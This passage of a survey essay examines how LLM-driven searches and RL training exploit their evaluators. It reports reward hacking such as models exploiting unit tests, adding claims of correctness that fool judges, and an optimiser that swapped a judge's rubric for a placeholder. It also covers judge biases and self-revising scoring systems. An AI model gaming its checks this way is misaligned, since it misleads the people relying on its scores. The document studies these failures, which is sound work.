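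*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a comparison in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited its tests in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The survey warns against inferring a general effect of scale from such figures. The two models differ in training rather than size, so the gap may reflect what reinforcement learning encourages more than it reflects ability.

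Other evidence suggests that greater ability can help an agent avoid exploiting its reward. In a Minecraft experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, an agent found a way to collect the reward for making an item without making it. A version pretrained on the early part of human games did not use this shortcut, because it was better at making basic tools, which gave access to more valuable rewards later.

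Hu and Tang found that using a stronger proposer barely changed how often rewrites did harm. When a larger model wrote instructions for the smallest one, the held-out gains on TREC were larger, at 26 to 33 points. Using more selection questions still reduced the overstatement in that setup.

This evidence suggests that the effect of a more capable proposer depends on the cause of the error. Errors due to chance depend mainly on the number of candidates and the amount of noise, and they matter less when the proposer offers more real improvements. But a more capable proposer can find more ways to exploit missing criteria and faulty code. Whether it does depends largely on whether an honest solution can score as high.

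### What each remedy can catch

Hiding the evaluator prevents some kinds of tampering. In Xin, Siow and colleagues' *EurekAgent* (2026), agents submit candidates to a separate service that returns scores, but they can't read or change the scoring code or the official results. The system still set a record for packing 26 circles into a square, for less than $11 in model fees.

Showing an agent only its scores doesn't prevent overfitting, because the scores still guide the search. The agent in *cua-speedrun* received only an error figure as feedback on each method it tried, and it still overfitted. A final test on unused data can detect overfitting, but only if it differs from the first test in the right way. A second set of questions from the same source can expose scores that were due to luck, but it will miss the same criteria the first set missed. Strict validation rules also have a drawback.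 In the comparison in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, telling agents to follow such rules slightly improved the submissions they chose but lowered the quality of the best ones they produced.

Correctness by construction limits candidates to forms that can't break a rule. FunSearch's skeleton for cap sets does this, as do the step functions that Georgiev and colleagues recommended after their overlap test proved exploitable. Skalse and colleagues draw a related conclusion from their theorem: preventing reward hacking means limiting either the possible policies or the amount of optimisation. But a restricted form may exclude the best solution, and it enforces only the rules its designers thought of.

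Formal proof covers every input rather than a sample, so it would rule out a kernel that gives the right answer only on the test data. It doesn't show whether the task was worth doing. If a benchmark operation contains redundant steps, a kernel that skips them is provably equivalent to the original, yet its large speedup may be irrelevant to real software. People also have to check that the formal statement matches what they want.

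Expert review can supply criteria that nobody wrote down. In another case from Dharna and colleagues, a learned controller kept the plasma in a fusion reactor stable for two seconds, which impressed the physicists who ran the machine. But it used magnetic coils intended for another purpose, which put the reactor under mechanical strain. The physicists asked the researchers not to use that strategy again, and the team removed those coils from the controller's options before retraining it. The physicists reviewed the strategy only after the controller had run on the real machine. An expert can rarely inspect every candidate, so a search may mostly explore solutions that the expert would reject at once.

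## Language-model judges in the evaluator's place

Unlike an expert, a language model can read thousands of candidates and score each one against plain-language instructions. People already use such LLM judges to grade medical answers, research ideas and other work that nobody has a formula for scoring. In a search loop, a judge can replace part or all of the evaluator.

In the notation used earlier, a candidate R leads to an output y = A(R), and the evaluator F scores y. With an LLM judge as the evaluator,

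F(y) = J(y, c, θ)

where c is the rubric and any other instructions, and θ stands for the judge's weights, the numbers it acquired in training. Once people have chosen c and θ, the score depends only on y and on chance, since a language model's replies can vary from run to run. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides such a score into parts:

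score = true quality + bias + noise

A judge's scores for the same output vary randomly, and averaging several of them reduces this noise. Averaging does not remove bias, such as extra credit for length or for an answer's assurances that it is correct, because the bias affects every score. A search exploits the judge when it increases the credit outputs get from bias while their true quality stays flat or falls.

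### Extra score, filter or sole evaluator

AlphaEvolve's users can add a language-model judge's grades to the scores their code computes, or use the judge to discard any program that fails a criterion. Novikov and colleagues say they have not optimised AlphaEvolve for evaluation by language models. They suggest using such evaluation for high-level ideas, before there is any code to run. Google Cloud's 2026 advice to customers is stricter: "Don't offload score calculation to the LLM".

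Filtering works best when a more objective test follows. In *CytoCoScientist* (2026), a system for biological research, a language model compares hypotheses in pairs on criteria such as scientific quality and novelty. The results determine Elo ratings, and only the four highest-rated hypotheses in each round are tested against patient data. That test can reveal that the model rated a poor hypothesis too highly, but a good hypothesis ranked fifth is never tested, so the error goes undetected.

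As the sole evaluator, a judge has no such test behind it. Whatever it scores highest survives.

### MADE: evolution by checklist

Zhao and colleagues built a search of this kind, with no computed score at all. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, describe a system called MADE that starts by having a language model split the user's request into yes-or-no requirements. For a chart, it might ask whether the chart is a scatter plot and whether it has a title. The fitness of a candidate is the share of the k requirements that it meets:

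g(v) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ) / k, where each vᵢ is 0 or 1

Zhao and colleagues expect a judge to answer narrow questions more steadily than a broad one such as "Is this chart good?". The search then runs as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, writes four candidates.
2. The system runs or renders each one and drops any that fail. GPT-4o, a stronger model, marks every requirement and suggests improvements.
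3. The best candidates pass unchanged into the next round. GPT-4.1 nano revises the top half, using the judge's suggestions, to fill the remaining places.
4. The search stops after three rounds, or earlier if a candidate meets every requirement.

Zhao and colleagues tested MADE on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Measure | Comparison | MADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DevAI (software) | Requirements met (%) | 39.9 (GPT-Pilot) | 61.9 |
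| DevAI (software) | Tasks solved in full (%) | 5.5 (GPT-Pilot) | 1.8 |
| InfoBench, hard set (complex instructions) | Answers meeting every constraint (%) | 72 (GPT-4.1 nano, one attempt) | 95 |
| BigGen (reasoning, planning and other skills) | Average grade, 1 to 5 | 4.28 (GPT-4.1 nano, one attempt) | 4.90 |
| MatPlotBench (charts) | Average grade, 0 to 100 | 46.2 (GPT-4.1 mini, one attempt) | 59.9 |

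GPT-Pilot, a rival coding agent, met 39.9% of the requirements, and MADE met 61.9%. MADE's best first-round candidates already met 48.5%, so evolution added 13.4 percentage points. Over the same rounds, the share of tasks solved in full fell from 3.6% to 1.8%, which matches a drop from two tasks to one out of 55.

The difference is only one task, but the loss is odd. MADE keeps its best candidates and stops when one meets every requirement, so it shouldn't lose a task it has solved if the judge and the final measure agree. They may have disagreed about that task, or the two figures may come from separate runs.

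The other gains depend on who did the final grading. Zhao and colleagues name GPT-4o, the judge that decided which candidates survived, as the final grader for BigGen and MatPlotBench. The gains were not automatic, because the final marks used a different scale from the checklist and the chart grades compared each chart with a reference image. But any bias that helped a candidate survive could also raise its final grade.

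The paper does not identify the grader for DevAI or InfoBench. Both measures count requirements met, as the fitness g does, so they are closer to what the search optimised than a customer's opinion of the finished software would be. The single attempts are also a weak comparison, because MADE wrote about 4.6 times as many tokens per task on InfoBench's hard set. Comparing MADE with the best of several independent answers would have been a fairer test of evolution.

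The judge's comments seem to have mattered as well as its scores. When Zhao and colleagues passed on only the scores, the average chart grade fell from 59.85 to 54.30, though the judge assigned these grades too.

They also had GPT-4o grade the same charts ten times at a high randomness setting. Differences between charts accounted for about 90% of the variation in single grades, and random variation between repeated grades accounted for the rest. These shares depend on how much the charts differ, so the same amount of noise makes up much more of the variation late in a search, when the surviving candidates are nearly equal.

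### A judge of mathematical insight

Anyone could check the answers to most of MADE's questions. Brown, He and colleagues (2025), in *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*, needed a judge for something harder to define. They used OpenEvolve to look for bijections, rules that match every item in one set with exactly one item in another. A good bijection helps explain why two sets are the same size. All three of their problems involved Dyck paths, which are staircase routes across a grid that never cross below the diagonal.

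The formal evaluator ran each program on a small set A and averaged three fractions: the share of the target set B that the outputs covered, the share of outputs that were distinct, and the share of outputs that belonged to B. Some programs scored high by listing both sets and pairing the items by position. This works for any two lists of equal length, so it has no mathematical value.

Brown and colleagues therefore added an LLM judge to give zero to programs that cheated in this way, check that the code matched its written description, and reward simple programs that revealed a structural link between the sets. The evaluator combined the judge's scores with the formal ones, and the judge's comments went back to the proposer.

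The judge and an explicit ban in the proposer's instructions stopped the pairing trick. But when the team had the same model score the same program repeatedly, the scores spanned the entire range. If the judge's three scores and the three formal fractions count equally, a program that improves from covering 8 of 14 targets to 13 gains about 0.12 in total, because its coverage and its share of distinct outputs both rise. A single judge score swinging from 0 to 1 adds 0.17, so noise can outweigh real progress. Giving the judge less weight reduces this problem but lets more worthless programs survive.

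The formal score was too coarse to help much. In one run, 73 programs defined 26 different mappings but had only 10 different coverage values. When programs tie on the formal score, the judge's noise can determine which one ranks higher. The same run produced the target bijection, which mathematicians already knew, after 60 iterations. Runs on the other two problems, one of them open, produced no bijection.

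On the open problem, a program had to turn each path into another with the values of two measurements, area and bounce, swapped. One program measured a path's area and searched through other paths until it found one with a matching bounce. It scored almost perfectly even with the judge in place. A mathematician would reject it at once, because finding an answer by search doesn't explain why one exists. The judge's instructions included examples of cheating, but they did not prevent this kind.

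The judge also had trouble with the problem's slightly unusual definition of bounce, and its early feedback concentrated on redefining the term until the team changed the prompts. In a separate project, Brown and colleagues looked for collections of objects that a given formula counts. Code could check the counts, but the team could not get reliable grades for how interesting the collections were. They found it hard to define what made a collection interesting, and some promising descriptions failed when they tried to construct an example.

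They conclude that LLM judges would work better as filters, for instance to remove cheating programs, than as scorers. Their experience also suggests that MADE's method of splitting a request into narrow questions helps only when good answers to those questions add up to what the user wants.

### Tournaments between hypotheses

Google's AI co-scientist uses language-model judges for goals that can't be assessed with a short checklist. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes how a scientist states a research goal in plain words and the system derives criteria from it, such as novelty and feasibility. Agents built on Google's Gemini models propose hypotheses, review them and compare them in pairs. Each hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200. The system compares leading hypotheses through a simulated debate over several turns,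 and weaker ones in a single turn. Another agent uses the leading hypotheses to write new ones, which then enter the same comparisons.

Across 203 research goals, hypotheses written later in a run had higher ratings. Gottweis and colleagues caution that these ratings are not based on independent ground truth. They also asked experts to rank the output of four AI systems on 11 goals without knowing which system had produced which output. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5. On a set of 15 goals, all four language models used as judges also preferred Co-Scientist.

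Laboratory tests gave a more independent check. Gottweis and colleagues asked the system for drugs with no earlier evidence of an effect on acute myeloid leukaemia, and experts chose three from its ranked list. Two had little effect. The third, KIRA6, halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, while halving the growth of non-leukaemia cells took 180 nanomolar. Two other leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so they were less sensitive than the non-leukaemia cells. The experts chose from the top of the list, so the results don't show how much the tournament's ranking helped.

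Access to facts outside its weights can greatly change a judge's scores. The reviewing agent gave ideas that researchers had already published an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without web search and 2.38 with it.

### Consistency and agreement with people

The scores in the bijection study were unusually erratic, but judges are often inconsistent on ordinary tasks too. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of comparisons from MT-Bench, the benchmark that GPT-4 graded in the DiscoPOP search. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) estimates that a majority vote needs 11 repeats on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 repeats. That much repetition would take a lot of compute in a search that needs thousands of scores. The study also finds that judges often pick a winner between two answers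 even when their own average scores for the two are nearly equal.

Setting a judge's randomness to zero makes it more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges this way. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, were highly repeatable but clearly favoured answers in a particular position. The table gives each judge's position bias, which is how far the share of wins for the first answer differs from one half. It also gives κ, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

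κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

| Judge | MT-Bench: agreement with experts (%) | MT-Bench: κ | JudgeBench: agreement with correct labels (%) | JudgeBench: κ | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | 0.511 | 96.4 | 0.841 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8 | 0.489 | 95.6 | 0.875 | 0.004 |
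| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 0.451 | 66.7 | 0.309 | 0.045 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5 | 0.437 | 80.4 | 0.578 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0 | 0.406 | 64.5 | 0.289 | 0.192 |

Ties probably explain part of the drop from percentages to κ on MT-Bench, because the percentages leave out cases in which the experts had no preference. The comparison between benchmarks is more informative. It shows that newer models have become much better at recognising correct answers but only a little better at predicting what experts prefer. On JudgeBench, which labels answers by objective correctness, the 2026 models are far ahead of GPT-4o, the judge in MADE. On MT-Bench, which records experts' preferences, all 21 judges have a κ between 0.376 and 0.511. Disagreement among the experts may limit how well any judge can do on MT-Bench.

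Norman and colleagues also found almost no tendency to favour longer answers, a well-known fault of earlier judges, in the judges they tested. This supports using them to compare existing answers, but it doesn't show what happens when a model trains for hundreds of steps to score well with a judge.

### Preference for a judge's own work

Judges also tend to score their own output too generously. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed it. All eight models did this, although the answers carried no names. Adding the names slightly reduced the effect.

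Judges can favor their own outputs even when the criteria are precise. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that a program could check, so the correct verdicts were known. One test asked judges whether code would pass particular unit tests. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark failing code as passing when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. These errors were rare, and 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct overall. On a test of simple instructions, such as using no commas, the bias was much smaller and was statistically clear for only two of the 12 judges. A majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

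The cause of self-preference is less certain. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections rather than generated text, which removed writing style as a clue to the source. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made each selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, even if the label was false. A familiar style may therefore explain much of the bias in blind tests on text.

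If one model writes every candidate, any self-preference in the judge raises all the scores by a similar amount and leaves their order mostly unchanged. Self-preference can distort the ranking when several models propose candidates, or when the search compares its candidates with work by people.

### What happens under sustained optimisation

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tracked a judge's errors while a 7-billion-parameter model learned to answer medical and science questions. The judge scored each answer against a rubric written for that question, and the scores served as the reward. Three stronger models from different companies then checked the scores.

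At each check, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria the judge had just begun to mark as satisfied. They measured the share that all three stronger models rejected:

| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Before training, GPT-4o mini, the cheaper judge, agreed with the stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. Both judges mistakenly accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, implied a point without stating it, or merely addressed the right general topic. With GPT-4o mini as judge, the trained model's score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score was still rising when training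 ended.

A more accurate judge did not make up for an incomplete rubric. On the medical questions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one trained using GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The three strong models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

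The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded something an answer contained, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, more of them false. These comparisons still rely on language models for the final judgment, so doctors might judge the losses to be larger or smaller.

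Models can also exploit a judge without adding useful content. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that trained models added claims that their answers were correct, and that judges sometimes gave credit for these claims. When the judge regraded the answers with instructions to ignore such claims, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. At one stage of training, all eight answers earned full marks on 41% of prompts, so the rubric scores no longer distinguished between those answers.

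Optimisation can also exploit the software around a judge. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, had one language model rewrite a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to human ones. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5. That default happened to be closer to the human average, so the error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the optimisation loop kept the placeholder as its best version. In Wahi's later system, a language model still reviews proposed changes, but a failed mechanical check overrules its approval.

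Other remedies change the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) presents a way to repair faults in a rubric before training. It also describes another method, which drops some criteria at random at each step so that a model never trains on the same rubric twice. Dropping criteria makes it harder for the model to exploit one badly worded criterion, but it can't penalise a fault in the model's output that no criterion mentions.

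### Loosening the constraint or disguising it

Language-model judges arguably loosen the evaluator's constraint because they let a search pursue goals that people can describe but can't compute. A judge can also credit qualities that nobody listed, whereas someone has to think of each quality before a coded evaluator can measure it. The judge has learned from a great deal of writing about clear prose, sound medicine and good code, so it can apply many standards at once from a short instruction.

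On one view, judges only disguise the constraint. If people choose the rubric c and the weights θ before the search, the judge J(y, c, θ) is as fixed as a distance measured in a simulator. Two candidates with the same expected score still tie, even if one is better in a way that J doesn't measure. The constraint is also harder to see, because nobody can list everything a judge rewards by reading its weights. By contrast, anyone who reads Eureka's formula for success on the kettle task can notice that it ignores the water.

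Both arguments describe J correctly. Three tests help to decide how much a particular judge loosens the constraint:

- Does it widen the range of tasks that a search can handle?
- Do its verdicts stay valid while the search optimises against them?
- Can the standard change in response to what the search finds?

Judges widen the range of tasks. MADE could improve charts and written answers without anyone writing a scoring program for each request, and Co-Scientist can rank hypotheses long before a laboratory could test them. The gain is clearest when a request splits into narrow questions that a model can answer reliably. A program could in principle already check some of those questions, such as whether a chart has a title, and for these the judge mainly saves the work of writing code. A person could describe the goal of mathematical insight, but the judge's scores were too unreliable to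 guide the search well.

The evidence on validity is much less favourable. A weak judge's errors grew as training continued, and a strong judge applied an incomplete rubric accurately while the answers got worse by broader standards. MADE's results are inconclusive on this point, because it considered at most 16 candidates per task and its final measures were not clearly independent of its judge. A short search with a strong judge may well be safe. A longer search needs a held-out evaluator that doesn't share the judge's rubric, and preferably doesn't share its weights. Validity is the most important test, because a goal isn't really searchable if the score stops tracking it once the search is under way.

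Most of these judges do not change their own standards. MADE fixes its list of requirements before it writes the first candidate. In the bijection study, the standard changed because Brown and colleagues noticed a trick and rewrote the instructions themselves.

Co-Scientist goes further by changing the instructions c during a run, in response to what the search has produced. One of its agents summarises recurring criticisms from the reviews and debates, and the system adds the summary to the other agents' prompts. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of a search for drugs against ALS, a disease of the nervous system. If 90% of reviews mention that a drug may not pass from the blood into the brain, the summary should lead the agents to check for this in every later review.

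The measured benefit is modest. On a test set the team built, the chance that a reviewer would score a correct solution above an incorrect one rose from 52% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. On a set of difficult science questions, it rose from 62.9% to 63.4%. The summaries help the reviewers apply the existing goal more thoroughly but don't give them a new one. The weights stay the same, and the research goal changes only if the scientist revises it after seeing the hypotheses.

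## Systems that rewrite their own scoring functions

Co-Scientist changes its reviewers' instructions during a run but not the scientist's research goal. Other systems write new scoring functions while they search, so people no longer settle F before the first candidate appears. Whether the evaluator then constrains the search less depends on what changes, what determines whether the change is an improvement, and what stays fixed. These are easy to identify in EvoX, which rewrites its search strategy and judges each strategy by the user's unchanged evaluator, but less obvious in systems that change the scoring code itself.

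### SAGA and the search for better objectives

Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, argue that the objectives scientists give to a search are often imperfect proxies, and that scientists normally adjust them as results come in. Their system, SAGA, automates the adjusting. The user writes a goal in ordinary language and can add background, starting objectives and starting candidates. Four modules then take turns:

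1. The planner, a language model, compares the latest results with the goal and proposes objectives. Each one has a description, a direction (maximise or minimise) and an optional weight.
2. The implementer turns each objective into scoring code. It reuses an existing function if one fits. Otherwise a coding agent looks up methods online, writes a program and tests it. If an objective can't be computed reliably, the planner has to revise it.
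3. The optimiser searches for candidates that score well. By default this inner loop is an ordinary evolutionary search, and its evaluator stays the same until the round ends.
4. The analyser studies the scores and the candidates, writes a report for the planner and decides whether to stop.

Scientists can take part to different degrees. In "co-pilot" mode they review both the planner's objectives and the analyser's report. In "semi-pilot" mode they comment only on the report, and in "autopilot" mode nobody intervenes.

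### From a written goal to 28 compounds

One application was antibiotic design. The written goal was to find new small molecules that are highly effective, safe and drug-like. The starting objectives were high predicted activity against bacteria, low predicted toxicity, novelty, the absence of familiar antibiotic structures, and similarity to compounds a supplier could make. A model trained on laboratory screening data predicted the activity.

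In the autopilot run that Du and colleagues document, the first round raised average predicted activity from 0.0008 to 0.1051 on a scale from 0 to 1, but average drug-likeness fell by 0.054 and average safety by 0.071. The analyser found that the more active molecules tended to be less drug-like (correlation −0.370), and that 80% of the highly active ones contained primary amines and 40% contained morpholine rings. The body tends to break down both structures quickly.

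The planner responded with two new objectives. One took a standard measure of drug-likeness and added penalties for complex molecules. The other scored metabolic stability:

M = max(0, 1 − 0.15a − 0.12m − 0.18p − 0.10k)

Here a is the number of primary amines in the molecule, m the number of morpholine rings, p the number of unprotected phenols, and k the number of aliphatic aldehydes and ketones. A molecule with two primary amines and one morpholine ring scores 0.58. The goal text doesn't mention metabolic stability, so this criterion came from the language models. Experts later confirmed that the function was sound, although its penalties appear to come from general chemical knowledge rather than measured breakdown rates.

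To see what the outer loop added, Du and colleagues ran the optimiser alone with the starting objectives. It raised predicted activity but reduced drug-likeness, while SAGA kept both high in all three modes. The comparison favours SAGA because the starting objectives omit drug-likeness, which the goal text mentions and the final checks measure. If a chemist had added it at the start, a fixed evaluator might have provided much of the same benefit. SAGA's final objectives also improved the results of REINVENT4, an existing molecule generator.

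It is also unclear how much repeated revision helped. In the main paper, Du and colleagues credit the two new scores with raising the share of molecules that passed the checks. But in the supplement, they report that objectives proposed after the first iteration brought no obvious improvement, and they include these two scores among them. SAGA may be most useful for quickly drawing up a good list of objectives, which could then stay fixed during a search.

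The final validation again involved people. The researchers searched two suppliers' catalogues for close relatives of SAGA's molecules and reran the computational checks, and experts chose which of the passing compounds to test. One of the two sets of compounds came entirely from co-pilot runs. Of the 28 compounds tested, four blocked more than 80% of *E. coli* growth at 128 micrograms per millilitre when combined with a substance that makes the bacteria easier to penetrate. Only one of the four showed minimal toxicity to both types of human cell at the dose needed to stop the bacteria. That compound is unlike any known antibiotic, but Du and colleagues note that it needs to be more potent. All the tested compounds came from SAGA runs, so the laboratory results don't show that revised objectives work better than fixed ones.

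A second experiment tested an evolved score more directly. SAGA designed nanobodies, which are small antibody-like proteins, to bind to a target used in cancer treatment. Three of the 24 designs tested in the laboratory bound to it. SAGA's combined score separated these three from the rest (p = 0.03), while none of the individual measures did. This is encouraging, but three successes are very few to judge a score by.

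SAGA therefore changes F in a way that Eureka and AlphaEvolve don't. It keeps the goal text and background, which Du and colleagues call the "persistent scientific charter", and gives both to the planner and analyser in every iteration. For the nanobodies, the background listed eight objectives that the planner always had to include. A new objective enters the search because a language model judges that it serves the charter. In the notation for LLM judges, c is the goal text and θ is the models' weights, and the models judge objectives as well as candidates.

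The metabolic stability score shows that this outer target is broader than a formula. But in autopilot mode, no check outside the computer can reveal that the models have misread the goal. Du and colleagues acknowledge that SAGA depends on objectives a computer can check, and that other problems would need feedback from experts or an automated laboratory.

### Janus and the expensive evaluator

*Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) revises its evaluators for a different reason, because the evaluator people trust is too slow to run often. The paper contrasts AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method, which a computer can verify in under a millisecond, with a fast-charging scheme, which takes about four days to test on physical batteries. The usual answer is a fast proxy trained on a few real results. The risk is that the search drifts towards candidates unlike those in the proxy's training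 data. In a demonstration with a fluorescent protein, a search guided by a frozen proxy raised the predicted score to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence of the chosen proteins fell to about 2.9.

In Janus, each proxy is a program. A language model writes its structure, using what it knows about the problem. For a computer network, the program might include a threshold above which traffic exceeds capacity and packet losses jump. Janus then fits the program's adjustable numbers to an archive of real outcomes. It grades each proxy e on the same archive:

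G(e) = λ₁(1 − R) + λ₂N + λ₃ρ

R is the quality lost by relying on the proxy's top few choices instead of the true best candidate. N measures how well the order of those top choices matches the true order, and ρ measures agreement across the whole archive. R and N get most of the weight because Janus uses a proxy mainly to pick a few promising candidates.

Janus searches in two stages. Several proxies first give each new candidate a provisional score, and Janus uses predicted quality, uncertainty and novelty to choose which candidates get the real evaluation. It also occasionally evaluates an unranked candidate, in case every proxy is wrong about it. Once the real result is in, Janus discards the prediction. Only candidates that pass the real evaluation can become parents, and the proxies that recommended a candidate gain or lose credit based on its result.

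Janus keeps changing its proxies but judges them against an outer evaluator that it never changes. A proxy that began to favour some other quality would make worse recommendations and lose influence. This protects the search against errors in the proxies, but Janus can't correct errors in the outer evaluator. In the battery experiments, for instance, that evaluator simulated 30 charging cycles at each of three temperatures, then predicted battery life from early wear. If that prediction is wrong for some charging scheme, Janus will train its proxies to be wrong in the same way.

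Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a simpler search that started from the same program and had the same budget of real evaluations, but had no evolving proxies. The table shows how many real evaluations each needed to reach 99% of the simpler search's final improvement.

| Task | Janus | Search without proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Charging batteries quickly | 32 | 82 |
| Managing network queues | 100 | 222 |
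| Routing light by wavelength | 40 | 48 |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | 3 | 15 |
| Restocking perishable goods | 5 | 29 |

The average saving was 59.1%, and Janus also finished with a better result on every task. Each method had only three runs, so the size of the saving on any one task is uncertain. The proxies also improved. When tested on 40 later candidates, the battery proxy went from 0.688 to 0.970 on a measure where 1 means a perfect ranking of the top three. Without proxy evolution, the final improvement on the light-routing task fell from 656% to 430%.

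The gains also depend on the language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, Janus did worse than the simpler search when averaged over the whole battery run, though it finished ahead. Janus used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many language-model tokens per real evaluation, which matters little when each evaluation takes days.

### Searching for novelty

Some searches drop the task score and reward candidates for being different. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that progress towards an ambitious goal often requires steps that look like failures. In their maze experiments, a simulated robot had to reach a target within a fixed time. The ordinary fitness function rewarded it for finishing close to the target, which drew the search into dead ends near the target.

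Novelty search scores a candidate x by its average distance from the k most similar behaviours seen so far:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), for i = 1 to k

Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest behaviour among the current population and an archive of past discoveries. In the maze, a behaviour was the robot's final position, and dist was the squared distance between two of these positions. A dead end earns a high score the first time a robot finishes there, but almost nothing after many robots have done so.

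On a moderately deceptive maze, novelty search needed an average of 18,274 trials to find a successful robot, while search guided by the fitness function needed 56,334. On a harder maze, the fitness-guided search succeeded in only three of 40 runs. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports that in a later comparison on a very hard maze, novelty search succeeded in 85 of 100 runs and objective search in none.

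Novelty search still needs a way to measure how behaviours differ. Lehman and Stanley write that this measure "must be fitted to the domain", just as a fitness function must. Theirs compares where robots stop, so two robots that stop in the same corner get the same credit even if one drove there smoothly and the other scraped along every wall. If they had measured steering style instead, the search would have collected different steering styles and might never have left the first room. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) likewise reports that, for groups of robots, the description of behaviour directly affects how well the search works. Lehman and Stanley also had to check each robot against the original goal to know when to stop the search.

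### A language model's sense of what is interesting

A simple measure of novelty can reward endless trivial variation. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) see this as a case of Goodhart's law and doubt that anyone can write a formula for what makes a task worth learning. They use a language model to judge this instead, because its training text includes a great deal about what people find interesting or boring.

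OMNI decides which tasks an agent should practise next. It first favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. It then gives a language model a list of tasks the agent already does well, asks which others are interesting, and multiplies the sampling weight of the boring ones by 0.001. One test used a simplified version of Minecraft with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones such as collecting a larger number of the same item, and 1,023 that were impossible for the agent. After the same amount of training, the results were as follows:

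| How OMNI or its rivals chose tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and interest (OMNI) | 82 | 14 |

The language model did almost as well as a reference version that used the researchers' own labels. This is good evidence that the model can recognise repetition, but weaker evidence that it can judge what is interesting in general, because the researchers had built the boring tasks from repeats, combinations and synonyms of the interesting ones.

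In a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, GPT-4 suggested tasks for an agent and wrote the code that decides whether the agent has succeeded. One suggestion was to slice a potato with a knife. The code checks that the potato is visible, then that the knife is visible, then that the potato is sliced, but it doesn't check that the agent used the knife. The language model writes both the task and the success check, and each new task can introduce a small mismatch between them.

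*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) goes further by generating the environments as code. After writing a new task, the system retrieves the most similar tasks from its archive and asks a language model whether the new one is interesting by comparison. A task that would have passed early in the run may fail later because the archive has grown. However, the model and its instructions stay the same, so the rule for judging a task against the archive is fixed.

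### The regress argument

These cases suggest a general argument. Suppose a system replaces one evaluator, F₁, with another, F₂.

1. Either some standard decides whether F₂ is better than F₁, or nothing does.
2. If a standard decides, the system may be able to revise that standard too, but then the same question arises about the revision.
3. If nothing decides, there is no reason to expect F₂ to be an improvement.

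It seems to follow that a system can reliably improve its evaluator only if it relies on a standard it doesn't revise. Philosophers face a similar puzzle about knowledge. If every belief needs a reason and every reason needs another, the chain of reasons must stop somewhere, go on forever or loop back on itself.

| System | What changes | What decides whether the change is good | What stays fixed |
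|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | The search strategy | Progress on the user's score | The user's evaluator |
| Janus | Cheap proxies | Agreement with real outcomes | The expensive evaluator |
| SAGA | Objectives, weights and scoring code | Language models' reading of the goal | The goal text and the models |
| Novelty search | Which behaviours still count as new | Nothing | The measure of behaviour |
| OMNI | Which tasks the agent practises | Learning progress and a model's sense of interest | The model and its instructions |

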